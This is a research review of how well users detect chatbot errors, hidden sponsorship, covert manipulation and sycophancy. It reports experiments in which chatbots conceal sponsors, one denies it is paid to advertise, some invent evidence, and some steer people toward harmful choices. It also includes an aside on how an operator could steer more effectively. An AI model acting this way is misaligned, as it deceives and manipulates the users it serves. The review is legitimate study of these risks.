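Users might do better on public controversies, where they have heard some of the arguments before, than on unfamiliar topics like fund fees and canoes. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in four studies, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a fact-checking program rated 91% of these theories false. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

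OpenAI's ordinary GPT-4o changed people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about the same amount whichever side it argued. Belief rose by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. About 23% of its factual claims supporting the theories were false, compared with 4.5% of its claims against them. Participants still rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it, and they thought the two versions of the chatbot were equally unbiased.

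Several of the findings do favour the truth:

- In a study of a GPT-4o variant without its usual safeguards, arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguing for it moved only 7% that far.
- People who had heard false claims then read that the AI might have misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted the claims one by one. In that same study, their belief fell to about six points below where it had started.
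- When the instructions told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favour of the theories shrank to 4.6 points, while its effect against them stayed at 11.

The last of these improvements came from the chatbot rather than from users getting better at judging what it said. In about 15% of conversations, GPT-4o did not argue for the theory at all, and in many of those it argued against it. When it argued for a theory using accurate claims, it could still mislead users by leaving out context. When newer models were allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and lowered belief by 14 points.

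Participants were more careful about what they would repeat to others. Before and after talking to one of these newer models, they wrote a social media post and said how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against a theory cut the proportion willing to share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that proportion by no more than nine points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care when their reputation is at stake, but someone who follows bad advice in private doesn't have that reason to be careful.

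In these studies, people who used AI often changed their beliefs less than others did, and people who trusted AI changed theirs more. But frequent users also changed their beliefs less when the chatbot was correcting a falsehood. This suggests that they resist persuasion in general without being better at telling reliable advice from unreliable advice, and they may have been that way before they ever used a chatbot. All the participants started out undecided, and the researchers measured belief within minutes, so people with firm views might respond differently and the changes might fade.

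### Confident wording as a clue

Users who get no feedback have to judge an answer by its content and its manner, most obviously how sure it sounds. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once with a crucial detail missing. The question about which tribe Geronimo led, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52% of those guesses were wrong, compared with 39% of their answers to the full questions.

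The wording of the answers gave little warning of errors. Three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a hedge was some evidence of error. But discarding every hedged answer would have reduced a user's share of errors only from about 44% to 40%. Given one right answer and one wrong one, a user who assumed the more hesitant was wrong, and chose at random if they sounded equally sure, would have been correct 56% of the time. The researchers had asked for concise answers and kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, which may have reduced both hedging and accuracy.

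People nevertheless act on this clue. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual speakers difficult trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on very confident openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Separately, the researchers had models answer thousands of multiple-choice questions with a phrase expressing their confidence. When GPT-4o used its most confident phrases, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and about 15% in Japanese. Multiplying the two rates estimates how often a person will accept a confident error:

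0.663 · 0.113 ≈ 7.5% in English

0.789 · 0.149 ≈ 11.7% in Japanese

This assumes that people can't spot which confident answers are wrong. The participants couldn't have done so because they never saw the answers. The models date from 2024, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions. The differences between languages may last longer. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do, but the participants also gave Japanese hedges less weight, so the extra hedging gave them no added protection.

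Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found more such differences when they asked native speakers of seven languages how sure an AI seemed to be. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence than others into the most doubtful phrases, and Japanese speakers read less into the most confident ones. The Japanese result could be consistent with the greater reliance that Rathi and colleagues observed in Japanese, because people used to polite understatement may act on advice even when the speaker sounds only fairly sure. Both samples were small. Rathi and colleagues had 45 bilingual speakers of each language, and Terranova, Birch and Ross had at most ten native speakers of each.

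Asking a chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage is no better. Terranova and colleagues compared several measures of models' confidence on multiple-choice questions and found that the numbers models stated matched their accuracy least well. Verbal phrases did somewhat better, and the consistency of a model's answers over repeated attempts was better still. The best measure was the probability that the model assigned to each option internally, which ordinary users don't see. But they can repeat a question in a new conversation, and if the answers differ, the chatbot was probably guessing.

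### Which everyday uses give feedback

Some uses of chatbots resemble the experiments with feedback. Goldman's account of track records implies that a user can soon check advice on a repair or a recipe, but not advice on a career or a pension. Even quick feedback may cover only part of the advice. For example, a program that runs correctly can still have a security hole that its owner won't discover until somebody breaks in.

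In other areas, including some where bad advice does the most harm, feedback is hard to interpret or may never come. Jones and colleagues mention job applications, which can fail for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. A patient who recovers after following a chatbot's advice might have recovered anyway. For questions about history, politics or a quarrel with a friend, users may never get a decisive answer.

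A good record in one area can also mislead people in another. Someone who has watched a chatbot fix her spreadsheets for a year has good reason to trust it with spreadsheets, but she may also trust its answers about her pension, which she has no way to check. The experiments did not test this directly, since all five conversations were about similar puzzles, but it is plausible because participants readily followed wrong advice from an adviser that had been right before.

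Five conversations in one sitting can't show what people learn over months of use. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to assistants that differ in accuracy about as much as real products do, then follow them as they ask their own questions. The researchers would tell some participants immediately whether a sample of the answers was right, tell others a few weeks later, and never tell the rest. The sample would have to include topics where people normally find out whether advice was right and topics where they don't, to show whether trust earned in one carries over to the other. Because giving people bad medical or financial advice on purpose would be wrong, researchers could plant errors only in answers to harmless questions and would have to rely on the assistants' own mistakes for the rest. They would also need to record separately how often people followed right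 and wrong answers. If experienced users followed fewer wrong answers but just as many right ones, they would have learned to tell them apart, whereas following fewer of both would mean they had only become warier.

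## Whether users notice that a chatbot is steering them

People who can't tell whether a chatbot's advice is right might still protect themselves by noticing whose interests it serves. A shopper who knows nothing about headphones can discount a chatbot's advice after realizing that it is pushing one brand. To measure how often people notice, researchers give a chatbot a hidden goal, let people talk to it, and look for signs that they suspected something. Researchers have to measure the chatbot's effect on people's choices separately, because it can influence people who notice nothing, and people who do notice may go along with it anyway.

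### The book-choice experiment

The most detailed evidence comes from the e-book shop that Salvi and colleagues built. Participants chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles, priced between $3 and $10, and expected to receive it. Because the researchers picked the sponsored fifth at random, those books were on average no better or worse than the rest. About 400 people used each of five versions of the shop:

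- The search engine listed sponsored books first, without saying so.
- The neutral chatbot also showed the sponsored book first, but gave every book its ordinary catalogue description.
- The persuasive chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored book strongly and never reveal the sponsorship.
- The labelled chatbot pushed just as hard, but participants read beforehand that it would promote some books, and each of those carried a "Sponsored" label.
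- The subtle chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored book without letting participants suspect it.

Each chatbot conversation ran on one of five randomly assigned models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b or Gemini 3 Pro. The model used made no significant difference within any version.

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then saw a list of the books from their session and marked the ones the system had seemed to favour.

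| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Of the books they marked, share sponsored | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Subtle chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would take a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect. Since 61.2% of the people who used the persuasive chatbot chose a sponsored book and only 22.3% reported any bias, at least 38.9% chose one without reporting bias. Some of them would have picked the same book anyway.

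### How the detection score works

A participant who reported no bias scored zero. One who did report it scored the share of her marked books that were sponsored, so marking two books, one of them sponsored, earned 50%. The score for each version is the average over everyone who used it. For the persuasive chatbot, that is roughly the share who reported bias multiplied by how well they then marked the books:

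0.223 · 0.801 ≈ 0.179

The group scored 82.1 points below the maximum of 100%. Participants who suspected nothing account for 77.7 of those points, and those who suspected something but marked the wrong books account for the other 4.4. Participants who thought the chatbot was favouring something usually knew what it was. The scoring was lenient in one respect, because a participant who had seen three sponsored books and marked only one of them still earned 100%.

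Some reports of bias had little to do with the sponsor. Of the people who used the search engine, 11.7% reported bias, but the books they marked were sponsored hardly more often than books marked at random would have been. They may have been guessing or reacting to something else, such as too many thrillers. Of the people who used the subtle chatbot, 14.6% reported bias, which is not significantly different from the search engine's figure. But these users correctly marked sponsored books 68% of the time, so a few of them had noticed the steering.

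### Strength against subtlety

Hiding the chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive, but fewer people reported bias. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the persuasive one raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points. The subtle one, which hid its intent, raised it by 13.9 points, about 60% less. Reports of bias rose by 11.6 points with the persuasive chatbot and by 3.9 with the subtle one.

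Some of the tactics that helped users detect the persuasive chatbot's steering also made it effective. On average, it wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. The subtle chatbot, which was told to keep its descriptions similar in length, wrote 29 more. It also tailored its praise to the reader less often and almost never gave rival books flat descriptions. Salvi and colleagues estimate that such differences in tactics account for 57% of the gap in influence between the two chatbots.

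A shop that cares only about immediate sales has little reason to be subtle, since more than three quarters of customers reported no steering even when the chatbot pushed hard. A shop that depends on returning customers, or worries that a journalist will compare transcripts, might accept the weaker effect of subtle steering. The few people who notice steering therefore give some protection to the many who don't, but it is limited, because people still chose sponsored books about one and a half times as often with the subtle chatbot as with the neutral one. More capable models may also lose less influence when they hide their steering.

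### The label and the debriefing

The "Sponsored" label and the advance warning reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, but this could be chance. The true effect could be anywhere from a 15-point reduction to a small increase. The chatbot sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Only 39.9% of this group reported bias, although all of them had received the warning. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people registered the label but didn't connect it with the chatbot's arguments. The wording of the question may also have lowered the figure, since a person who sees an openly labelled advertisement might not call it bias. If so, the detection score understates what this group knew, and it is more striking that more than half of them took a sponsored book after reading that the chatbot would promote some.

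Participants could then keep their book or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, and the five versions did not differ significantly. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points with each of the three chatbots that had tried to persuade, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points with the search engine. In the persuasive chatbot's group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, and five people switched from the dollar to the book.

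Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction, since most people stood by their choice. But participants could only keep the book or take a dollar for it, so someone who now preferred a different book could not switch to it. The decline in the labelled group was nearly the same as in the groups that had seen no label, so people in the labelled group evidently learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the label.

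People were also just as satisfied when the chatbot steered them. They rated their overall experience 4.16 out of 5 with both the persuasive and the neutral chatbot, and 3.85 with the search engine.

### Advertisements inside answers

In the book experiment, people knew they were shopping. An advertisement may be harder to recognize when someone has asked for help with something else. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, under the pretext that the study was about the chatbot's personality. For some participants, the chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, worked a product related to the topic into its answers, nearly eight times per conversation on average. Whenever an answer contained an advertisement, some of these participants also saw a small "Sponsored" link below it.

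Between 67% and 88% of the people shown advertisements, depending on the group, noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant wrote, "I did notice coursera and linkedIn but never felt it was sponsored", and assumed the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the product links for references. People who used GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements rated it as more credible and helpful than people who used it without advertisements did. Half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link missed it, and no more than four clicked on it.

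Some participants worked out what was happening, and about 18 asked the chatbot about the advertising. One complained that it had said no when asked whether it was being paid to advertise. A suspicious user therefore can't settle the matter by asking, particularly if the operator has told the chatbot to keep quiet, as Salvi and colleagues did.

In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, a later article about the experiment, Tang and Shin (2026) write that the advertisements influenced people's choices about products. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about noticing, because it consists mostly of participants' own reports afterwards, and nobody had to buy anything or choose between products. The groups were also small, with about 30 people each. However, the chatbot advertised at every remotely relevant opportunity, so people may well miss more of the advertisements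 in a product that shows them only occasionally.

Tang and Shin advise users to look for faint disclosure text, to be wary when a chatbot recommends a little-known brand, and to watch for sudden changes of tone. This is sensible advice for spotting an out-of-place product, such as the design app that appeared in the middle of one participant's cover letter. It would have helped much less in the e-book shop, where all the titles were popular and much of the steering came from how the chatbot described the unsponsored books.

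### Hidden aims in advice on purchases and feelings

Asking people directly about bias can make them suspect it. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, avoided this by never asking about motives. Their 233 participants each considered three prewritten situations about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful tracker might have a low price but a costly subscription, and a harmful response to the quarrel might be to blame oneself for everything. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

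A neutral version of the chatbot had instructions to help the user. A manipulative version could earn 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the good one. A second manipulative version had the same goal plus a list of tactics, including flattery, guilt and false urgency. The researchers then read participants' general comments for signs that they had sensed an ulterior motive.

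| Situation and measure | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: commented on influence | 0 of 40 people | 5 of 38 | 11 of 38 |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: commented on influence | 1 of 39 people | 3 of 37 | 4 of 41 |

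Of the 154 people who talked to a manipulative chatbot, 23 (15%) remarked on its influence. This is a minimum, since others may have noticed and not mentioned it. Most people described these chatbots as helpful. Among people making purchases, though, 79% called the version that used tactics helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one, so some users were less pleased with it even if they didn't say why.

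The list of tactics did not make the chatbot more influential. It may have made the steering easier to notice in the purchases, where 11 people commented on it with the list and five without, though with groups this small the difference could be chance. If the difference is real, crude tactics can expose a chatbot without making it more influential, and an operator would do better to state the goal and leave the choice of tactics to the model.

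Whether people noticed the influence was also a poor guide to how strong it was. They switched to harmful options more often when making purchases than when dealing with emotional problems, even though they also commented on the influence more often when making purchases. Hardly any of the people swayed by advice about emotional problems remarked on it. It may not occur to people that a chatbot could have a reason to recommend that they blame themselves for a quarrel.

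### What a suspicion is worth

A user who feels that a chatbot is favouring something has to decide how seriously to take that feeling. The e-book experiment allows a rough estimate. Suppose, as in the earlier example with headphones, that she thinks there is a 5% chance that a shop's assistant is steering her, or odds of 1 to 19. Of the people who used the persuasive chatbot, 22.3% reported bias, compared with 10.7% of those who used the neutral one. If her feeling is as reliable as their reports, the odds become

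(1/19) · (0.223/0.107) ≈ 0.11

which is a probability of about 10%. If she notices nothing, they become

(1/19) · (0.777/0.893) ≈ 0.046

or about 4.4%. Her impression that the conversation was fair should hardly reassure her. Against the subtle chatbot, the two results are 6.7% and 4.8%, so it scarcely matters what she felt.

This calculation treats the neutral chatbot as honest, although it showed the sponsored book first. It also relies on answers to a direct question, which may itself have prompted some of the false alarms. Unprompted suspicion seems to be better evidence. In Sabour and colleagues' trial, 15% of the people with a manipulative chatbot commented on its influence, but only one of the 79 with a neutral chatbot did. Starting from the same 5%, such a comment would raise the probability that a chatbot is manipulative to 38%. That figure depends heavily on a single person, and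 would be 17% if three people in the neutral groups had made one.

### Conversations outside the laboratory

Evidence from ordinary use is much scarcer, and it concerns sycophancy more than hidden sponsors. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. So that nobody had to read the conversations, the researchers used a model to look for cases in which the chatbot could distort a person's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. In a validation test, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

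Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. When the chatbot risked distorting someone's beliefs, it was usually by agreeing too readily with what the person already thought, and rarely by inventing facts.

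Users seldom objected. In a separate collection of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. This fits the satisfaction scores in the e-book shop, but it doesn't prove that these users failed to notice anything. Many had asked for this kind of answer, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply want to defer to someone. People also tend to rate a conversation before they find out how the advice turns out.

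Some users did realize later that something had gone wrong. In about 0.018% of conversations, people appeared to regret acting on the chatbot's advice. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message it had drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". In another 0.048%, people had apparently adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. Most of this second group went on believing it. Both figures are probably too low, because the researchers could see only one conversation at a time. They missed anyone who regretted a message but never told the chatbot, and anyone who never realized there was something to regret.

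None of these people were dealing with a known sponsor, so the study can't show how often customers notice commercial steering. A company that steers its customers would have the records needed to find out, but little reason to publish them.

### Paid participants and small stakes

Salvi and colleagues paid people $2 for a session of about 11 minutes. Someone who wants to finish quickly may notice less than a customer spending her own money. But the participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, and had all agreed to take part in studies that might deceive them, so they may have been more alert to tricks than ordinary shoppers. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

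The stakes were also low. At worst, shoppers in the e-book study ended up with a well-reviewed novel that someone else had picked, and the decisions in Sabour and colleagues' trial were hypothetical. People choosing a pension might examine the advice more closely, though they would also find it harder to judge. Salvi and colleagues told their chatbots that participants had consented to being deceived, which a real shop couldn't honestly say. Without that assurance, some models might refuse to conceal a sponsorship, but most of the models in Wu and colleagues' flight tests favoured the sponsor after only a suggestion in the system prompt.

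In both experiments, participants gave their impressions only at the end. A participant may have had a moment of doubt and forgotten it, or become suspicious only when she saw the question about bias. Researchers could reduce this problem by letting people flag anything odd as they went along, but a flag button would suggest that there was something to find.

All these experiments also took place in a single session. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at Britain's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) argues that a chatbot's influence accumulates with repeated exposure. In a month-long trial there with 3,500 people, participants sought more companionship from chatbots even as they enjoyed it less. The trial didn't test whether people notice steering, and familiarity could make steering easier or harder to notice. A customer who visits the same shop every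 week has more chances to see that its assistant keeps returning to one brand, but she may also have stopped looking.

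## Why subtle steering goes unnoticed

Fewer than a quarter of the people who used the persuasive chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' e-book shop reported any bias, although it was strongly promoting certain books. Psychologists have several explanations for failures like this. Most come from decades-old studies of how people deal with one another or with objects such as stockings and photographs, and researchers have tested only some of them with chatbots. The explanation that careless users overlook obvious tricks fits the evidence rather badly.

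### The presumption of honesty

Communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that people presume honesty until something prompts suspicion. In a 2014 paper, he lists five triggers: an apparent motive to deceive, a dishonest manner, a message that contradicts itself, a conflict with something the listener knows, and a warning from someone else.

A steered answer may give a customer none of the usual reasons for suspicion. Suppose a shop's chatbot recommends brand A headphones because the shop earns a commission on them. If the shop hides the commission, the customer sees no motive. The chatbot has no body language to read, its praise for brand A is consistent, every fact it gives may be true, and nobody else is in the conversation to warn her. When Park, Levine and colleagues asked students in 2002 to recall a lie they had uncovered, most had learned the truth later,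 from other people or from physical evidence. Hardly any had relied on the liar's manner alone. A customer who has bought the wrong headphones seldom gets that kind of evidence.

Presuming honesty is also a sensible policy most of the time. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the research on lie detection in 2006 and found that people correctly judged 61% of truths and 47% of lies. Suppose that 95% of chatbots' recommendations are honest, and that a user who scrutinizes each one does as well as those people did. She will be right

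0.95 · 0.61 + 0.05 · 0.47 ≈ 60%

of the time. A user who believes everything will be right 95% of the time. But every one of her mistakes will be a steered recommendation, and she will never catch one.

There is good evidence that people give one another the benefit of the doubt, although Sperber and colleagues think listeners remain slightly vigilant throughout. The evidence that people do the same with chatbots is indirect. Most people in Jones and colleagues' experiments sided with the chatbot from the first conversation, despite a warning that it might be wrong, but they may have believed it because it seemed to know a lot, without forming any view of its motives.

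### What people cannot observe in their own judgement

A user who notices that her opinion has changed may still not know why. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little access to the causes of their own judgements. In one of their experiments, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would.

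Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in 2014 that the shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and liked each new pair slightly better. In that case "it seemed the best quality" was a truthful report, and the order explains why it seemed so. This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but the user of a steered chatbot can still truthfully report that one pair of headphones seemed better without knowing that a caveat about the other pair made it seem so.

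People can even defend choices they never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. People caught about a quarter of the swaps at most. Some who missed a swap praised details that only the wrong face had, such as earrings. Hall and Johansson's group, which called this choice blindness, later got similar results with jam and tea in a supermarket.

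A chatbot makes this sort of explanation easier, because it supplies reasons along with its recommendation. A reader who took a sponsored novel can truthfully say that she liked the sound of the plot, but she can't compare her choice with the one she would have made without the steering. Researchers make that comparison by using a second group of people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot that either took their side or opposed them. On a seven-point scale, those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right than those whose chatbot opposed them. Each participant saw only her own rating and had no reason to think it was too high.

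Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says in Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) that users know chatbots flatter them but not that the flattery is making them more self-centred. The older work makes this plausible, but the study's experiments measured what participants thought of the quarrel and of the chatbot, and did not ask whether they felt they had changed. The evidence for this explanation therefore comes mainly from experiments with stockings, faces and jam, which people may care about less than their quarrels or their savings. A proper test with chatbots would ask users what had swayed them and check their answers against the choices of people who had seen a different version.

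### Fluent text and useful help

People also tend to believe what they can read easily. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easier or harder to read against the background. People were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had found in 1977 that repeating a statement has a similar effect. The usual explanation is that readers take the ease of reading as a sign of truth and don't attribute it to the colour of the text. These effects are mostly small and are easiest to find with statements people are unsure about.

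Chatbots write clearly about everything, which may well make their answers more believable. But this is extrapolated from experiments with short printed statements. Fluency also explains less than it first appears to, because it should make honest and steered answers equally believable. It could favour a sponsor only if the chatbot described the sponsor's product more fluently than the rest. Salvi and colleagues' chatbots came close to doing this when they gave unsponsored books flat, perfunctory descriptions.

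It probably matters more that steering comes mixed with real help. Shen and colleagues imagine a lonely user whose chatbot has a hidden incentive to keep her dependent on it. Because she is introverted, the chatbot offers to be the one place she can come to. The offer is comforting, and she had asked for comfort.

Akbulut and colleagues' experiments show how often open manipulation appears in such a mixture. In the conversations about public policy, another language model searched the replies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, pressure to conform and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only a covert goal. If the tactics were scattered at random, the chance that a conversation of five replies contained none at all would be

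0.697⁵ ≈ 16% with instructions to manipulate

0.912⁵ ≈ 63% with only the goal

Tactics probably cluster in some conversations, which would leave even more conversations with none. So even a user who could spot all eight tactics every time would find nothing in most conversations with a chatbot that was quietly pursuing a goal.

### Why agreement passes for fairness

Users have even less reason to look for bias when a chatbot agrees with them. Sperber and colleagues describe how listeners check a message against what they already believe, and an answer that matches a user's beliefs passes that check.

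The quarrel experiments provide the best evidence on this cause because they tested it directly with chatbots. In these experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma from an internet forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either defended or criticized what the writer had done. Those who read a defence felt 43% to 62% more in the right, depending on the study, and were 21% to 28% less willing to make amends. The effects were smaller, at 25% and 10%, among the 800 people who discussed their own quarrels in live conversations. Of the messages participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% contained an apology or an admission of fault when the writer had received criticism, compared with 50% when the writer had received agreement.

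Participants nevertheless thought the sycophantic chatbot was the better adviser. They trusted it 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that 7% of people who used the sycophantic chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the other chatbot, a difference that could easily be chance.

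In two studies, participants described a chatbot that was biased in their favour as unbiased about as often as one that was biased against them. Stanford University takes this as a sign that users could not tell when a chatbot was too agreeable, but the evidence for that is limited. The researchers did not ask participants to rate the chatbot's fairness. They searched participants' written comments for the idea, and more than nine in ten people in each group had not mentioned it. The other chatbot was not an impartial comparison either, at least in the live conversations, because it was instructed to treat the user's conduct as unjustified.

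In a further scenario study, Cheng and colleagues asked participants how objective they thought their adviser was. The more objective they thought it was, the more its agreement affected them. People might be less wary of an adviser that seems neutral, or those who found a reply convincing might then have judged it to be objective.

Agreement is hard to see partly because the chatbots seldom told people outright that they were right. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called this unconventional but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship, in the tone of a counsellor's report. In the live conversations, fewer than a tenth of the sycophantic chatbot's replies invited the user to consider how the other person might see the matter. A user who is angry with her sister won't notice that her sister's point of view is missing.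 Neutral replies may not help either, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took them as approval.

### When the more accurate chatbot earns less trust

If users see a chatbot's agreement as a sign of fairness, they may see its disagreement as a fault. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. An objective version was told to judge claims on their merits and disagree politely when it had grounds to, two others were told to support and validate the user, either mildly or strongly, and a baseline version had no special instructions. The researchers ran all four through published tests, then assigned each of 200 people one version with which to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard.

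| Version | Right answer after repeated challenges | Cleared both sides of the same quarrel | Discussions that strengthened the user's opinion | Discussions that lowered the user's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 24.6% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

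All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test in which nobody argued with them. They differed in how readily they gave up a right answer under pressure, but people's trust ratings did not reflect this difference. People rated their trust in the objective version at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the baseline, and found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. The strongly sycophantic version, which almost always accepted a wrong answer under pressure, got ratings that did not differ significantly from the baseline's.

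This doesn't mean that people prefer falsehoods, because participants never saw the test results and the policy questions they discussed had no right answer. Naveed and Fain also did not separate disagreement from the tone in which it was expressed, so participants may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its independence. But the result shows that users can't infer how firmly a chatbot will hold to the truth from how trustworthy it feels. It also fits badly with the idea that users penalize excessive flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people seemed to correct for the usual amount of flattery when making decisions, but perhaps they can do that without thinking less of the flatterer.

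People who talked to the objective version were more likely to come away less sure of themselves than people who talked to the baseline, an effect users might value later. The overall difference between the four versions on this measure narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

### Conversational style

Besides agreeing with users, chatbots can make false claims more believable by sounding conversational. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State. The researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants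 found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even when the claim was absurd.

Liao and Sundar think that people ordinarily have a low opinion of machines' intuition and judgement, but that a conversational manner makes them set that opinion aside. Sundar adds that a conversational answer, unlike printed text, seems made for the question. On this account, the conversational style removes a doubt users would otherwise have, and they would find it hard to notice that it was missing.

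One of the scenario studies in Cheng and colleagues had a different result. Half of the replies sounded neutral and half sounded like a warm, close friend, but warmth made no significant difference to how right participants felt or whether they wanted to make amends. The two findings are compatible. Liao and Sundar's participants had to judge a medical claim that most of them knew little about, so they may have relied on manner because they had little else to go on. In a quarrel, a verdict in one's own favour is probably persuasive in any tone. A user who is wary of gushing replies will therefore catch some sycophancy but miss the kind written in a neutral, professional tone.

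Both were single encounters. People who talk to the same friendly assistant every day may stop noticing its manner or come to find it grating.

### The belief that others are easier to influence

Many people know in general that chatbots flatter and advertisers persuade, but they may still expect a persuasive message to affect others more than themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the third-person effect in 1983. Researchers have since found it repeatedly with television, advertising and political campaigns, and a 2008 meta-analysis by Ye Sun, Zhongdang Pan and Lijiang Shen confirmed that it is robust.

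In 2007, Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler proposed an explanation that follows from the limits of introspection. People judge whether others are biased by watching what they do, but judge themselves by looking inward. When they find no trace of influence, they conclude that there wasn't any. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, they would find no trace whether or not something had influenced them.

Some people are harder to influence than others, so a user who thinks she is one of them may be right. But most people can't be less susceptible than most others, and the quarrel experiments give little support to those who consider themselves exceptions. Cheng and colleagues found that the effects of sycophancy persisted after they accounted for age, gender, personality and familiarity with AI. In one of the three studies, though, the effect on people's sense of being right was stronger among those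 with a favourable attitude to AI.

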